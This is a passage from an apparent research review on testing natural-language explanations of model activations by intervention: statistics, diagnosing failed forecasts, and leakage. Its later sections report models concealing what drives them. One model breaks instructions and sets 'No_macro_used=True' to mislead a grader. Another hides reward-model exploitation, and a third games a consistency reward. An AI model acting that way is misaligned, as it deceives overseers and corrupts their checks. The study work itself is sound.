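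This floor limited the tests in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026). The paper compares 12 ways of selecting the attention heads (parallel units inside attention layers) that a model needs in order to use an image. Kadir and Sonntag blocked each selected set of heads from attending to the image and ranked the loss of accuracy against the losses from blocking random sets in the same layers. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, but Holm's method requires the smallest of 12 p-values to be about 0.0042 or lower. For two of the selections they drew 250 random sets, which lowered the floor to 0.0040, and both passed with a corrected p-value of 0.048. The effects of these two were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average random set, so the p-value mostly reflects the number of random sets. Several other selections beat all 20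 of their random sets but could not have passed, so their failure is not evidence that the model can do without those heads.

Using 3,999 separate controls for each of 200 explanations on 30 prompts would take about 24 million runs. If all the features are in one layer and the tests use the same prompts, token positions and KL divergence, all 200 tests can share one set of controls, which takes only about 120,000 runs. Sharing controls makes the tests dependent, but the Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid.

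### Choosing the best setting

Trying several layers and strengths adds hidden tests. With 6 layers and 5 strengths there are 30 settings, and if the tests are independent, a useless explanation has a 79% chance of passing at least once, up from 64% in the earlier example with 20 settings. Neighbouring layers and strengths usually give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

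Researchers normally search for the best setting when they want to steer a model well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one widely used steering method tries every layer and keeps the one with the largest effect. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a full search takes 110 steered runs. Ranking the layers by how well their activations separate the behaviour, then steering at only the top three, took 15 runs and typically matched the best layer. Tests of explanations could narrow the search in the same way, as long as the ranking doesn't use the results of the interventions.

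Selection also inflates the estimated effect, because the largest of many estimates tends to be large partly by chance. If 30 independent settings have no real effect and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the largest estimate will still average about 6 points. Testing the chosen setting on new data removes this bias, because the chance error in the first sample doesn't carry over.

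*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) shows how to choose settings on one set of questions and measure success on another. It compared places in a prompt from which to take a steering vector, using the first set to choose the layers and strength. Over five random splits, the better sources still raised the success rate on the second set by 20 to 41 percentage points, which results from the first set alone could not have established.

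When there is too little data to split, the controls can go through the same search. The experimenter tries each random direction in all 30 settings, keeps each one's best result, and ranks the real direction's best result among those results. This gives a fair p-value, but the reported effect is still inflated.

### Variation from the scoring pipeline

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary choices of method change the scores of automatically written labels. The scores all measure how well a label matches the inputs on which a feature fires, so the results don't directly concern interventions. They tested sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varying the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the labels, the wording of each label, and the type of autoencoder.

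The table shows the percentage of the variance in Apertus-8B that each source accounts for. Simulation and fuzzing are the activation-based tests described earlier. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the label.

| Score | Text collection | Random draw | Label writer | Wording | Autoencoder type |
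|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

In Pythia, the autoencoder type accounted for no more than 2% of the variation in any score. A researcher who compares two types of autoencoder using one text collection and one draw could therefore mistake an effect of those choices for a difference in quality. Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a feature can be easier to describe on Wikipedia than in computer code. That explanation doesn't apply to variation between random draws. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

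This instability was not visible in the average scores, which were similar under most conditions. But for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues call their variance estimates approximate. They also kept the layer and the scoring model fixed, so changing either could add more variation.

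Intervention scores depend on most of the same choices, and also on the intervention's strength and token position. This study did not test whether they are more stable. Its proposed remedy, which also applies to intervention scores, is to repeat the whole procedure with at least one new draw of prompts and report how well the scores of individual features agree. Van der Ben and colleagues regard an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features, as poor if it is below 0.5.

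### A model results paragraph

All the numbers in this example are invented.

> The test covered 200 explanations of features in one layer, with 30 new prompts each. The experimenters had chosen the layer and strength by trying 30 settings on 60 other features. The interventions made the forecast outcomes 18 percentage points more common (95% interval 14 to 22), compared with 3 points (2 to 4) for random directions of equal KL divergence. Forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.210 without the explanations and 0.180 with them, an improvement of 0.030 (0.009 to 0.051). Shuffled explanations made the score worse by 0.006 (from 0.020 worse to 0.008 better). All intervals come from 10,000 resamples of whole explanations. For 31 features, the real direction moved the forecast outcome more than all 3,999 random directions did, and all of them passed Holm's correction at the 5% level. The Brier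 score improved by 0.024 with a second judge and by 0.033 with a new draw of prompts.

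## What a passed or failed forecast shows

Every forecast tests an explanation together with its bridging assumption, so a failure can be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation has a 60% chance of being true and its bridging assumption has a 50% chance. The forecast passes 90% of the time if both are true and 20% of the time otherwise. If the explanation is true, the chance of a failure is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.45$. After a failure, the probability that the explanation is true is

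$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.45}{0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 46\%$$

If another test had already confirmed the bridging assumption, the same failure would have lowered the probability to 16%. Much of what an experimenter can learn from a failure therefore depends on follow-up tests.

### Finding the cause of a failure

| Possible cause | Further test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
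| Poor forecaster | Add the bridging assumption to the explanation in plain words, or ask another forecaster. | The forecast is now right. |
| Weak intervention | Raise the strength in steps, within the natural range. | The forecast change grows with strength. |
| Destructive intervention | Lower the strength in steps. | The forecast change appears before the text breaks down. |
| Wrong layer | Patch the whole activation at other layers. | The patch works at another layer but not at this one. |
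| Backup pathway | Hold later components at their normal outputs and repeat the ablation. | The forecast change now appears. |
| False bridging assumption | Patch the whole activation at the same token, at every layer. | No patch works, although a probe finds the content there. |
| False explanation | Test a forecast from a rival explanation. | The other checks find no fault, and the rival forecast passes. |

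A retest after a diagnosis is a new forecast, and the original failure stays in the record.

Checking the forecaster comes first because it requires no new runs of the subject model. Pres and colleagues tried using small language models to estimate how likely a reply was under a stated rule. The estimates hardly varied, and it was hard to get the models to apply the rule rather than judge whether the reply was good. If a forecaster has these problems, its failed forecasts are weak evidence about the explanation.

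To tell a weak intervention from a destructive one, the experimenter needs a scale. Ahmad and colleagues use the value $a$ that a unit takes on the test prompt and the value $a'$ it takes on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. If an intervention sets the unit to $v$, its dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the unit its opposite value. For example, if the unit is at 6 on the test prompt and 2 on the matched prompt, setting it to zero gives a dose of $2(4 - 0)/(-4) = -2$, so an ordinary zero ablation overshoots the opposite value of 2. On another prompt, the same ablation might barely move the unit. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off beyond −1, so a series of doses between +1 and −1 is the most informative.

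*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a backup pathway hiding an effect. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name. Removing all three changed the correct name's lead, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

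Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the main heads are removed. When they removed the main heads and held these backups at their normal outputs, the correct name's lead fell sharply. They describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues think such components oppose the main signal all along. The test is useful on either account because holding the components at their normal outputs prevents them from taking over and keeps any existing opposition in place.

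*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering fails at a layer both when the concept isn't there yet and when it is there in a form that steering can't use. A probe can help distinguish the two cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the mouse edit worked only about half the time: the plan may matter more at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly. Patching other layers would test the first reason, and patching several tokens at once would test the second. Replacing the reconstructor's vector with a real activation from a couplet about a mouse would test the third.

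*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues that a failed test supports only the verdict "not established" for the site, strength and output tested. This is the right default for a single failure. But if a positive control works and the confidence interval excludes any effect of useful size, the failure is evidence against an effect at that site.

### Word leakage and other shallow passes

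A forecast can also pass for a simpler reason than the one the explanation gives. The mouse edit put the words "mouse" and "house" into the text that the reconstructor read, so the resulting vector may have made those words more likely in general without changing any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility, and some of their outputs fit it. For example, one line ends "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which contains both words but makes little sense.

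The timing of the effect is some evidence against the simplest version of word leakage. The researchers steered only at the line break, and the edited completion they show has "mouse" at the end of the line. A vector that only promoted the word might have produced it earlier. But later layers could have copied the promoted word forward, so the timing doesn't rule out leakage.

An experimenter can test for leakage in three ways:

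- Add the same vector while the model writes about something else, such as the weather. If "mouse" appears there too, the vector promotes the word in general.
- Apply the logit lens to the vector to see which words it promotes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that a direction's steering effect depends on how much weight this calculation gives to the target word.
- Score something other than the word itself. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tells its judge not to reward a text merely for mentioning the target word once, and to look for a change in meaning.

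The edit from "reward" to "penalty" is stronger evidence because promoting the word "penalty" would not make the model answer 37. For the edit to produce that answer, the model has to connect the penalty with even numbers and then avoid them.

This difference affects how strongly a pass supports the explanation. Take the explanation from the start of this section, with its bridging assumption confirmed. If word leakage would make the forecast pass 80% of the time even when the explanation is false, a pass raises the explanation's probability only from 60% to 63%. If the forecast would pass 30% of the time when the explanation is false, a pass raises that probability to 82%.

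A shallow effect can still be larger than the effect of a random direction. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In one model, a direction fitted to the endorsed option predicted that option with $R^2 = 0.95$, and steering with it had a larger effect than steering with a random direction in all three runs. But a direction fitted the same way to shuffled labels had 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't require the correct labels. This comparison may overstate how much of the effect is shallow, since directions fitted to shuffled labels can lie close to the real one, as Luo and colleagues found.

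An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives constructed examples in which an unnatural activation opens a hidden pathway and produces the behaviour the experimenter expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Repeating the test at natural strength makes an unnatural pathway less likely but can't rule it out.

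### Belief, stored instruction or leaning

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward edit as evidence that the verbalizer's text captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the model's choice but object that the result doesn't show it is a belief. The activation might instead represent the task instructions or a leaning towards a particular output. Steering would move the answers in the same direction in all three cases.

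New prompts can separate these readings because the readings lead to different forecasts. In the table, the system prompt still rewards even numbers, and the experimenter applies the same steering vector, from "rewarded" to "penalized". Each cell gives the predicted change from the unsteered answers.

| User's request | Belief that even numbers lose points | Stored instruction to avoid even numbers | Leaning towards odd numbers |
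|---|---|---|---|
| The original request for an odd integer | More odd numbers | More odd numbers | More odd numbers |
| "A is 14 and B is 15. Reply with one letter." | More B | More B | No change |
| "Give any integer. This answer will not be scored." | No change | More odd numbers | More odd numbers |
| "Give the integer that would score worst." | More even numbers | No more even numbers | No more even numbers |

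The request for the worst score is the most useful test. If the model combines information about scoring with its goal, reversing the goal should reverse the effect of steering, which would not happen with a fixed instruction or leaning. The question with lettered options is a weaker test, because an abstract leaning towards oddness could also favour B. The experimenter should assign the odd number to each letter half the time, in case the vector just favours one letter.

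These forecasts assume that the model would act on a real penalty. The experimenter can check this by writing the penalty into the system prompt, without steering. If the model doesn't then choose even numbers when asked for the worst score, that request can't distinguish between the readings. This check matters especially here because small changes to the prompt altered Opus 4.6's behaviour.

If all the forecasts in the "belief" column pass, the activation carries information about scoring that the model can use for different goals. Whether that counts as a belief depends partly on how we define the word.

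### One pass supports one claim

A passed forecast supports the claim that produced it, not the sentences around that claim. The mouse edit bears on whether the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It does not support other parts of the text, such as the invented "Foolish poetry!" header.

Claims about motive are harder to verify, because nobody can check them against the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a rigged tool. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and also referred to deception. A separate analysis of the model's features supported the claim about the early answer but didn't test whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The references to deception appeared only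 at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to mislead.

The Russian replies raise the same problem. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. If removing the Russian direction switched the reply to English, this would support a claim about what sets the reply's language. Testing whether the model took the user for a native Russian speaker would require a separate forecast, for example that the model would also start explaining English idioms.

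Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims about what an activation does separately from claims that identify it, and marking the former as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They would also use the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the chance that an uncheckable claim is wrong. This is a sensible caution, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two rates are similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured errors only in claims about the input text. Among those claims, broad ones about a text's theme were true more often than ones about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once.

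*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) similarly separates two tests. One measures how well someone can predict from an explanation without seeing the source text, and the other checks whether the source text supports each claim. An explanation can do well on prediction because one claim is useful, even if several others are false.

### Models that conceal what drives them

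Interventions are especially valuable when a model's own account leaves out the real cause. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, removing the expert's endorsement showed that it had raised the rate at which the three main models chose the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations would not have revealed this. When asked afterwards why they had chosen that option, three of the four models tested cited the endorsement in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

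The same holds for activations, since the experimenter measures a change in the answer and doesn't have to trust what the model wrote. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro against instructions and then added the variable "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's texts described an attempt to mislead a grader, but the model's output contained no reasoning about a grader. One could forecast that steering away from the grader content would make the model drop the variable, whatever it wrote about its reasons.

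Experimenters usually test only the factors that appear in the decoder's explanation. If the explanation leaves out a hidden factor, nobody writes a forecast about it, and even a long list of passed forecasts won't reveal the omission.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, shows how such a blind spot can arise. Bersia and Gaintseva used the secret-word task with copies of Qwen3-8B and words such as "leaf" and "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. An oracle trained on a model with a given secret might be expected to become especially good at finding that secret, but the opposite happened:

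| Oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the original model | 94% | 99% |
| Activations of a model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Activations of a model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles still contained the information, since a probe could find the secret word inside them. Undoing the fine-tuning in some middle layers partly restored their ability to name it. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" could still detect "moon" but gave "leaf" a low probability. The table covers the models for which the effect was clearest. For models trained to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller. The study used only one base model and five words, so we don't know how common such blind spots are.

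Natural language autoencoders can miss things too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward model and conceal this. The autoencoder's texts mentioned reward-model bias at a layer just before the middle of the network, but at a layer two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned individual biases without mentioning the reward model. In a safety test involving blackmail, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbalizer's texts mentioned this suspicion. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per reply, but even the texts for tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

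A decoder can also name the wrong factor. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the decoder mentioned "book" in 40% of its descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models that researchers had trained on other words. A correct mention of "book" from this decoder is therefore weak evidence.

Training removes some unwanted content but not all of it. The researchers who started one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately implausible descriptions trained another on descriptions that all included the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 of about 780 steps. When the researchers instead put praise of Carthage throughout the descriptions, only 9% of texts mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. They suggest that such content takes up limited space without helping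 the reconstructor.

False claims can survive reconstruction training because they vary with the activation, so the reconstructor can learn from them. In the normally trained autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Training would therefore probably remove a slogan that appears in every text, but it might keep a text that consistently misnames a hidden factor.

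Before relying on a decoder in an audit, the experimenter should plant a known factor, check that the decoder's explanations include it, and count how often they include it when it is absent. Using a second decoder with different training also helps, as does testing some factors missing from both decoders' explanations.

### Training explanations on the score

If a forecast score measures the quality of an explanation, a natural next step is to train decoders to raise it. Pres and colleagues did something similar with ordinary behaviour instead of interventions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write rules about when it would refuse a request, and rewarded rules that a jury of language models judged consistent with its replies. On 400 borderline requests, the rules it wrote after training eliminated 81% of another model's errors in predicting refusals, whereas the rules it wrote before training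 had increased errors by 9%.

But the reward could also rise during training without the rules becoming more informative. In early versions, the model often ended up reporting that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone predict a particular refusal.

Another way was to narrow the rule to extreme cases. One user asked the model to look for signs that university applicants from minority backgrounds might not fit in. Before training, the model's rule prohibited discrimination, but it agreed to help, so its consistency score was 0. After training, it still agreed to help, but its rule now prohibited things like recipes for explosives and instructions for suicide. All eight jurors judged the reply consistent with this rule, even though their instructions were to reject rules irrelevant to the request.

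When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model complied with nearly every request. Vague and specific rules scored about the same because there were few refusals to predict.

A decoder trained to forecast intervention outcomes could fail in similar ways. If most interventions change nothing, it could raise its score by writing explanations that imply no effect. It could also make only claims that are obvious from the prompt, or use phrases broad enough to fit several outcomes.

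Rewarding an explanation for how much it improves on a forecast made without it removes much of this incentive, because a vague explanation then gets no credit on items that are easy to forecast anyway. The experimenter should also choose the interventions, so that the decoder can't pick only easy ones, and should include enough cases on both sides of each predicted boundary.

Other scores can discourage particular kinds of evasion. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a word into a prompt, such as "secretly" in a story about someone working late. It then compares whether the word changed the model's decision with whether the model's explanation mentions the word. A model that always lists every possible factor scores badly, as does one that never mentions any. Bauer and colleagues score separately whether an oracle's description is concrete, specific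 to the problem and falsifiable.

A decoder and a simulator that train together might also develop a private code, in which odd wording signals the right forecast. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their verbalizer and reconstructor for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little sign of a code. The same check would work for forecasts, because a useful explanation should still help after someone rewords it.

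Even with these precautions, a score used in training is no longer independent evidence. Šekrst and Geld argue that a proper check must be one that the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to. An experimenter could therefore train a decoder on ablations and test it on patches, with prompts and a forecaster not used in training.
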